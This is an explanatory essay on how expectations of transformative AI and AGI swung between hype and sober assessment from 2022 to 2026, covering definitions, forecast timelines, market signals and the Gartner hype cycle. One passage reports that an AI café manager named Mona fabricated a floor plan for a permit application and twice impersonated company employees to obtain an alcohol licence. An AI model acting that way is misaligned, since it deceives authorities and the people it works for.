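# Why Expectations of Transformative AI Swing Between Hype and Sober Assessment

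## What is expected of transformative AI, and what counts as hype

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, but companies, investors and governments already act on guesses about it. Those guesses have swung between excitement and disappointment several times, most recently down in late 2025 and up again in 2026. Commentators often attribute these swings to hype growing or fading. That explanation is hard to check while "AGI", "timeline", "expectations" and "hype" each have several meanings, because a swing in one sense may not be a swing in another.

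### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The usual wording comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which any one of these is enough:

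- AI systems could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, is itself the main driver of such a transition.

Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that most readers take the term to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business conferences, which is a far smaller change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise notes that consultants were already describing AI as transforming business, though those effects fell far short of what Karnofsky meant by the term.

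Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks a person can, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. The entry *Transformative AI* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, distinguishes these terms, which refer to capabilities, from transformative AI, which refers to effects. Karnofsky's own text blurs this distinction, because the first two items of his detailed definition describe what AI systems could do. AI could therefore meet them while the economy had barely begun to change. He concedes that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. AI might also transform the world without being general, by speeding up a few important sciences.

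AGI has the least settled definition of these terms. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define it as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose to measure it with the test batteries psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several others, arguing that human cognition is not itself general. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points to a confusion between breadth and level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but not very good. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in 2023 that the generality of these models meant AGI had already arrived.

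In December 2025 James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, predicted that there would be no AGI in 2026. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Huang gave no definition and no test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Without one, nobody can determine whether Landay's prediction was correct.

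A change of definition can also be mistaken for a change of forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses "AGI" for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026 he put the even-odds date for AGI at December 2030, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid 2028 as his date for a lesser milestone, the "Automated Coder". This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A reader who treats both milestones as "AGI" would think his forecast had moved two and a half years earlier. About a year and a half of that was a change of mind, since his date for the Automated Coder had previously been late 2029. The other year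 came from switching milestones.

### Timelines

A timeline is an estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive. An honest forecaster gives it as a probability distribution, which spreads their belief over many dates. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might write down the following at the start of 2027.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
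| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 25% (2.5% a year) | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the total probability of arrival reaches 50%, here the middle of 2030. Both correctly summarize the same belief. There is no average arrival date, because the belief includes some chance that transformative AI never arrives.

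Suppose 2027 and 2028 pass without transformative AI. The forecaster strikes out the first two rows and scales up the others so that they add to 100% again. With no other news, the median moves back by more than four years, to the end of 2034, even though the forecaster has not changed their view of how hard the problem is.

Newspapers confused these terms. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The title came from Kokotajlo's mode, 2027. His median was already 2028, and co-author Scott Alexander described the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. When the group issued new estimates around the turn of the year, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, or with the output of a model run with a different author's assumptions. The median had moved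 from 2028 to December 2030, and counting from 2027 overstated that delay by a year.

Forecasters also need to state their assumptions. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the same group admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. It decided that its future dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown would move to earlier dates under that rule without having learnt anything about AI.

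### Four things that go by the name of expectations

An expectation is a shared statement about a technology's future that people act on, whether or not anyone has worked it out carefully. For AI, the term covers forecasts of capabilities and economic effects, as well as market prices and public attention.

Respondents to the survey behind *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected substantial advances in AI but only modest effects on economic growth. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in standard medium-run forecasts. The economists predicted this growth while giving a 47% chance to a scenario in which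 AI runs semi-autonomous research laboratories by 2030, and 14% to a faster one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Even supposing the fastest scenario, they put growth by 2050 at 3.5% a year, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). An economy doubles in about 28 years at 2.5% and in about 20 at 3.5%, which is a big difference but still hard to call a new industrial revolution.

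Forecasters can disagree even about capability alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people may expect the same scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, and still have timelines decades apart because only one of them thinks the scores are strong evidence of general ability.

AI stocks rose in 2025 while two forecasters pushed back their capability forecasts. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to about 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from 2032 to 2035. Over the same year, AI companies accounted for 80% of the gains in US stocks, according to Pohl of the University of California, Berkeley. These two don't represent all forecasters, but rising stocks and later forecasts are compatible in any case, since a company can earn a great deal from AI that is nowhere near AGI.

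Expectations of transformative AI should raise interest rates, because investors have less reason to save now if they expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tested this on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell instead, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. The falls clustered around releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress, because forecasts on the site Metaculus moved the date for AGI earlier after them.

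On the simplest model, the average release lowered investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or else lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an end to scarcity) by about 0.1 percentage points. It is also possible that the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save most of them, or that investors see a richer state as a safer borrower. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. The result is therefore decent evidence that investors take large effects from AI seriously, but poor evidence about which effects they have in mind. Whether a release counted as "good news" also depended on the forecasting question, since releases that pushed the Metaculus date for AGI later still tended to raise the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040.

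Finally, public attention can stay flat even as AI advances. The AI Futures Project had forecast that AI would become much more prominent to the public. By mid-2026 it judged that AI was advancing at 70 to 90% of the speed in its scenario, yet the opinion survey it had chosen to measure prominence showed no rise. The group calls this its biggest predictive error, but suspects that the survey is a poor measure, because AI seemed plainly more prominent than a year before. That may be right, but it is a convenient explanation to reach after the forecast missed.

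### What counts as hype

Hype is the promotion of expectations beyond what the evidence available at the time supports. This definition follows the philosopher Intemann (2020), who wrote *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* to clarify a word that researchers had been using in conflicting ways. She argues that hype exaggerates a technology's benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or leads an audience to conclusions the evidence does not warrant. She calls similar exaggeration in the pessimistic direction alarmism.

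Hype differs from lying because it requires neither a false statement nor an intent to deceive. Intemann's example is a 2016 newspaper story about stem cells injected into stroke patients, under a headline about "stunned" researchers and a patient who could walk again. The article said that the trial had eighteen patients and tested only for safety, but it still left readers thinking that the treatment worked. Theranos, by contrast, was a case of fraud, because the blood-testing company made up what its machines could do.

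Optimism alone does not make a prediction hype. Every prediction goes somewhat beyond the evidence, and someone who explains why they think a technology will work, and gives it a one-in-three chance, has misled nobody. Hype also differs from a bubble, in which prices and spending rise beyond what later returns justify. Hype may help inflate a bubble, but people can hype a technology that no one invests in, and investors can overpay even when they rely on careful forecasts.

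Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when it is made, not on whether it turns out to be true. In 2020 several heads of government promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 on the strength of two studies with fewer than forty patients each. Even if the drug had turned out to work, the promotion would still have been hype, because people who needed to decide in 2020 had no good reason to believe it. A careful forecast, on the other hand, can be wrong without being hype or alarmism. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he, like the crowd of forecasters, had "badly underestimated" progress on two AI benchmarks, and he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to about 2050.

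So the outcome does not show whether a prediction about AI was hype. Earlier enthusiasm may have been reasonable even if AI disappoints, and people who promised success without grounds were not good forecasters, even if AI surprises everyone.

Intemann acknowledges a weakness in the definition: how much evidence is enough depends on the audience and on how much a mistake would harm them. A bold claim may be harmless in a grant proposal, where expert readers can discount it, but harmful in an advertisement for patients. Two honest people can therefore disagree about whether a claim is hype. *AI 2027*, for example, repeatedly stressed its uncertainty, but the team kept a year in the title that was earlier than any of their medians, partly because, as Alexander wrote, it would be annoying to change. Intemann counts misleading emphasis as exaggeration even when the facts are complete. By that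 standard the complaint about the title has some merit, though "alarmism" would fit a story that may end in catastrophe at least as well as "hype".

Claims about AGI are harder to judge than claims about a drug. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change so distant and vague that hardly anyone can check them now, even as they continue to attract money. He objects that AGI is neither clearly defined nor technically feasible. His objection about definition has held up better than the one about feasibility. A distant promise can still be assessed by asking what its author knows now. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, explained how he reached that figure, and said how far he trusted it, whereas Huang's remark includes nothing comparable to examine.

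### What a sober assessment asks

In December 2025, *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025) summed up the mood among the university's researchers as a shift from asking whether AI could do something to asking "How well, at what cost, and for whom?" Slightly adapted, these are the questions to ask about any AI system: how reliably does it work, what is it worth, and who uses it for what?

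Business people interviewed for Axios's *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) raised questions about AI's reliability, worth and use. Andy Markus of the telephone company AT&T said that an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, gets the right result only if it gets each step right. If every step succeeds 99% of the time and no mistakes are caught, a fifty-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. On AI's worth, the investor Venky Ganesan supplied the phrase "show me the money" used in the article's title. Ryan Gavin of Slack, which makes office messaging software, expected companies to create hundreds of agents per employee and then leave most of them idle, like unused software licences.

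## How expectations moved from 2022 to 2026

### ChatGPT, the alarm of 2023 and the doubts of 2024

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. For some months, much of the public discussion was about danger. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Both warnings, like the enthusiasm, rested on the expectation that far more powerful AI could come soon.

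No laboratory paused, but over the next year none released a model clearly a generation beyond GPT-4. By the summer of 2024 investors had begun to complain. In June Goldman Sachs published a report titled *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, and David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia calculated that the industry needed about $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending. In the autumn, reports spread that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, was bringing smaller gains as companies scaled it up. Many people concluded that AI had reached a plateau.

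### Reasoning models and the excitement of early 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem in a field such as mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. OpenAI announced the successor, o3, on 20 December. Goldman (2024) covered the announcement for Fortune in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, and the full headline also included the question of whether this was AGI.

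On 5 January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He added that in 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. VentureBeat (2025) pointed out that he gave no date for AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Nothing that happened in 2025 could therefore have disproved his claim about AGI. He did give a date for agents, but he hedged that prediction with "may" and limited it to the first ones.

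Two weeks later, some fans believed OpenAI had already built AGI, because its employees had been posting teasers about the new models. Altman had also been promoting the models, but he told the fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, Fortune (2025) reported.

Other heads of laboratories were just as bullish. A year later, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), by Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, collected their statements. It reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "a country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three. The scenario *AI 2027* reached a huge audience in April 2025. Wiblin thinks the excitement ran slightly ahead of what people in the field believed, including the people who wrote the scenario.

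### The fall of late 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman had said that talking to it was like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. On the first day, the component that decides how much thinking a question needs broke down, which made the answers worse. Users also protested the loss of an older model, GPT-4o, so loudly that OpenAI brought it back. In July 2026, Wiblin (2026) judged in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend in capabilities, but that "in the public imagination it was a massive flop".

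Some forecasters noticed the trend at the time. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt found that the length of software tasks AI could complete had grown in 2025 at the usual rate or somewhat faster. He expected it to keep doubling about every 170 days for two years. But in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he later gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true.

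A model can be on trend and still disappoint if people compare it with the wrong thing. Someone who had last used GPT-4 would have found GPT-5 a big improvement, but by August OpenAI had already released much of that improvement in o1 and o3. The name led people to expect a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the remaining improvement was smaller than that. This and the broken component are probably a large part of why the launch went so badly.

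On 17 October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents were "slop" and that it would take about a decade to get them working properly. When asked about the bottlenecks, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). His remarks lent support to the forecast of FutureSearch itself, a forecasting company that had worked on the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027* and had predicted that superhuman programmers would take about three times as long as its co-authors thought.

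In mid-December MIT Technology Review published a set of articles called *Hype Correction*. In the lead essay, AI editor Will Douglas Heaven argued that the companies had promised more than they delivered and that 2025 had been a year of reckoning, though he did not think the technology worthless. That month Lynch reported from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that "AI evangelism" was giving way to "AI evaluation".

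### Why forecasters moved their dates back

At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031. A year later, they expected it in November 2033. In a talk recorded on 29 January 2026, Wiblin offered an explanation for this shift that was mostly about how reasoning models work.

Companies had hoped that a model trained on tasks with checkable answers would also get better at tasks without them. Training models to follow instructions had already generalised surprisingly well. Reasoning models did become much better at mathematics, logic and code, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline because it closed off one route to very fast progress.

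Another worry was how much computing power further progress would need. Wiblin, relying on analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, said that more than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from letting them think for longer. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but there weren't enough chips to go from a minute to a hundred minutes. Training the models further also looked compute-intensive. A model may reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right, not which page went wrong, so each attempt teaches it very little. Ord estimated that this kind of training might be a millionth as efficient as pretraining.

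Wiblin also described older doubts that people had started to take more seriously. Patel had complained that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. One reason he and others gave was that models lack "continual learning", so they do not pick up a job over the first few months as a new employee does. Another doubt was that even a company that automated all its programming would still have to choose which experiments to run and find the chips to run them on.

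Wiblin said he was not confident in this account, because each time a method of improving AI had run into diminishing returns, the companies had found another. He also rejected a separate story, which he thought circulated mainly among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 showed progress had more or less stopped and AI was basically useless. Forecasters had moved their estimates for AGI later by a little over two years, but much of the public discussion assumed it was no longer coming.

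### The reversal

Wiblin has since called that talk possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever published. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and over December tens of thousands of programmers using it through the coding tool Claude Code found that it could do substantial projects alone. Karpathy, who was one of them, wrote "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the change to an earthquake.

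80,000 Hours presented this as a complete reversal, which goes a bit too far. Karpathy was talking in October about agents that could do an employee's work in general, and in December about programming. He clearly changed his mind about coding agents, and very fast, but someone could think coding agents are superb and still believe that an AI employee is years away.

Altman's prediction that the first agents would join the workforce in 2025 arguably came true about a month before the year ended, with agents built by an OpenAI competitor.

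Wiblin was surprised that this happened without visible progress on continual learning or any of the other supposed obstacles. As far as he could tell, the companies had simply trained models with more data and computing power, until mistakes at each step were rare enough that handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it. This is plausible, because raising an agent's success rate at each step from 99% to 99.8% raises its chance of completing a fifty-step task from about 60% to about 90%. Opinion can therefore change abruptly while capability rises smoothly, because an improvement of less than one percentage point turns a tool that programmers have to watch into one they can leave alone.

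Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had a similar surprise. METR measures the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In mid-January 2026 the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, and she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast "much too conservative". The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of hard enough tasks. By July the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, somewhere between 12 and 24 hours.

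Wiblin recorded his second account on 3 July. He counted five reasons to expect AGI sooner:

- Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he would have guessed.
- The revenue of AI companies was growing faster than almost anyone had anticipated.
- Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code it merged, and that each member of staff shipped eight times as much code as 18 months before.
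- Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had made six months' progress in three.
- Thinking time was turning out to be cheaper than he had said in January.

In the last of these, Wiblin withdrew one of the main arguments of his first account. Models were indeed reasoning for hundreds or thousands of times longer than a few years earlier, but largely because people were giving them bigger tasks. Redwood Research found that the cost of getting an AI to succeed at METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the cost of employing a person. Wiblin noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

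He was cautious about the others too. Mythos was reportedly about five times the size of its predecessors, which could explain a single jump, and over the next two months Anthropic's progress seemed to return to its old rate. Code is also only part of AI research. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos could suggest better research directions than its staff, the model did better in 64% of the cases where staff already thought they had gone wrong, but in only 20% of those where they thought they had chosen well.

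The main evidence on the other side was that AI still did messy work badly. Andon Labs put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a real café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, which would have been unthinkable a few years before. But it also invented a floor plan for a permit application, twice impersonated Andon Labs employees to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin pointed out that many cafés run by people fail as well.

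Overall, his timeline shortened by about a year. He now thought it plausible that AI could fully automate AI research in 2028, but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. This was a smaller change than one might expect from the third great wave of AI hype he described in the same talk.

### Mathematics

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin found the result hard to interpret. The model had methodically tried one approach after another and used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Few people were trying to refute the conjecture, because most believed it was true. OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems it had attempted.

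The result counts against the view that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out, though all the ideas it used were already in the mathematical literature. It is weaker evidence about when AI will be able to run a business, because mathematics has clear questions and checkable answers, which suit the way companies train their models. Wiblin therefore decided to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and to watch the café instead.

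### One group's dates

The AI Futures Project has published enough dated forecasts to compare the mood with the views of two careful forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which the project compiled up to January 2026. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April.

| When | What was happening | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
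|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | ChatGPT appears | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | The alarm has died down | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | Talk of a plateau | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around New Year 2025 | Excitement about o3 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* comes out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | GPT-5 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Doubts about agents | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Coding agents catch on | December 2030 | January 2035 |
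| April 2026 | Enthusiasm has returned | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Until the middle of 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts hardly followed the general mood. Kokotajlo kept the same date through the alarm of 2023 and the doubts of 2024. In February 2025, a few weeks after Altman's most confident statements, he moved it later. An argument about the gap between high benchmark scores and real work had persuaded him, and he suspected that the slowdown in pretraining had made him receptive to it. Lifland moved his date about three years earlier between January and mid-2024, while investors were losing patience, though he no longer remembers exactly why. From the summer of 2025, both men's forecasts moved in the same direction as everyone else's, first later and then earlier, although in January 2026 the two had not yet reacted to the coding agents that had amazed programmers in December.

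The group's forecasts for programming are harder to follow because the milestone changed. In April 2025 it forecast a "superhuman coder". In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the Automated Coder, a similar but somewhat easier milestone. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Lifland's own forecast moved by only about two years, from 2030 for the superhuman coder to early 2032 for the Automated Coder. He had never fully believed the old model, which forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028.

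In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. The AI Futures Project explained that newly tested models had continued the fast recent trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo now assumed a doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, but after seeing Opus 4.6 he thought one-year tasks would be enough. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. So perhaps a third of his revision came from lowering the requirement, and most of the rest came from assuming faster progress.

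By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, according to the chart in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland's was January 2030. The group called the new timelines "slightly shorter", which understates Kokotajlo's shift of more than half a year.

The August forecast relied mainly on a new method that starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI had doubled their speed, adding an extra 1x. He assumed that this extra would double every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed of 20x, or an extra 19x. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model also includes AI accelerating its own development, which gives an earlier date.

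The calculation's weak point is its starting figure. METR had measured a speedup of between 1.04x and 1.2x in a study it believed was biased downwards, whereas Anthropic's staff reported 4x. The same calculation gives spring 2029 if it starts from 1.2x and autumn 2027 if it starts from 4x.

### November 2026

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds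 better AI.) METR's estimate also superseded Wiblin's observation in July that Anthropic's progress had returned to normal, which he had warned was based on two data points.

Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress was now about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. By this measure the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put progress on the scenario's numerical predictions at only roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

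The new forecast used another milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of AGI, in the sense used in the table, arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo's dates had therefore returned almost to where they were when Altman wrote his blog post. Lifland had said in August that his forecast of 2030 for the superhuman coder was looking better than the old model's December 2028. By November he expected a more advanced system to arrive before either date.

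Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Several of their methods also start from METR's estimate or from self-reports by Anthropic's staff, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some people were overreacting and others were only catching up with what the companies had been reporting for months. He also noted that Patel, whose interviews had shaped the pessimism of late 2025, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, spoke of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

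Wiblin had said in July that many people inside the companies were also scared of what was coming and desperate for extra time. He pointed to *Pacing the frontier*, a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. The employees' call for a way to slow down seems unlikely to be marketing, though a company may benefit from rumours that its models are formidable. METR's assessment is still better evidence of how fast AI is advancing because it gives numbers with a range, although Anthropic redacted part of it.

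### How the Stanford predictions fared

The Stanford faculty whom Lynch interviewed in December 2025 expected a year of realism. One of them, James Landay, predicted that there would be no AGI, which cannot be scored without an agreed definition. He was right that heavy investment in data centres would continue. Wiblin put the industry's capital spending on AI at about $600 billion for 2026. Landay also expected more companies to say that AI had not raised productivity outside a few areas such as programming and call centres. This is harder to judge, because the growth in AI companies' revenue suggests that their customers were getting something for the money but does not show which kinds of work became more productive.

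He was wrong about the technology. He thought that models were levelling off, partly because companies were running out of good data, and that smaller models trained on better data were the way forward. Selecting data carefully may well have helped, but models did not level off, and one of the year's biggest jumps came from what was reportedly Anthropic's largest model.

Angèle Christin, a communication scholar, predicted more realism about AI and moderate effects in many cases, and thought the bubble "might not be getting much bigger". Programmers were already abandoning that realism when her prediction was new. Julian Nyarko, a law professor, expected tests based on real professional work to steer AI towards harder tasks. He mentioned GDPval, OpenAI's test comparing models with experienced workers from 44 occupations. When it appeared in September 2025, the best models beat the workers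 about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer over one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, though the graders were by then AI models. On AA-Briefcase, a newer test that imitates a month of messy office work, Fable fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

Some of the predictions were worded so loosely that they could hardly turn out wrong. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz wrote that medicine would "soon" have its ChatGPT moment. The bioengineer Russ Altman wrote that the field "may" learn which of two ways to combine biological data works better.

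The economist Erik Brynjolfsson predicted that arguments about AI's economic impact would "finally give way to careful measurement". The arguments continued, but researchers did turn to evaluation. Andon Labs tested AI in a shop and a café, Redwood Research worked out what AI's successes cost, and METR went into Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up research. Most of the Stanford faculty seem to have assumed that closer measurement would lower expectations. But METR's assessment, the closest measurement of the year, was the main reason Lifland and his colleagues moved their dates for transformative AI earlier.

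## The hype cycle model and how well it fits the record

The fall in expectations in late 2025 and the rise in 2026 look like two stages of the hype cycle, a model that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. In this model, people first expect far too much of a new technology, then lose faith in it, and eventually find out what it is good for. Gartner sells more than 130 charts that place technologies along these stages, according to the company's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. The model appeals to people who build or invest in AI because it presents disappointment as a stage that comes before success.

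### The five phases

Two Gartner analysts, Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, described the phases roughly as follows:

- Technology trigger: a breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity, usually while there are only prototypes.
- Peak of inflated expectations: media coverage grows and start-ups crowd in, but the first products are expensive and hard to use.
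- Trough of disillusionment: the products disappoint, journalists lose interest, and some suppliers merge or fail. Fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted the technology.
- Slope of enlightenment: better products appear, and users learn where the technology helps.
- Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption begins, typically when about 30% of the intended users have the technology or are adopting it.

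The word "plateau" refers to expectations. The number of users grows fastest during this stage, so the technology may still have a long way to spread.

### Adding two curves

Linden and Fenn attributed the first rise to "vacuous hype", mainly in the media, and the second to better performance and growing adoption. Howard Fosdick, whom they credited as a forerunner, had drawn usefulness and publicity as separate lines in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*. He proposed to measure publicity by counting such things as trade-press articles and conferences.

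Gartner merged the two into one line. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe the result as a bell-shaped curve of enthusiasm added to an S-shaped curve of maturity. A simple version of the sum is

exp(−(t−2)²/2) + b/(1 + exp(−(t−c)))

where t is time in arbitrary units. The first term is enthusiasm, which peaks at a height of 1 when t is 2 and then fades. The second is maturity, which climbs towards a final height of b and is halfway there when t equals c. The table compares two made-up technologies that attract exactly the same enthusiasm.

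| Time | Enthusiasm alone | Total if maturity is late and weak (b=1, c=6) | Total if maturity is early and strong (b=3, c=3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 2.65 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.98 |

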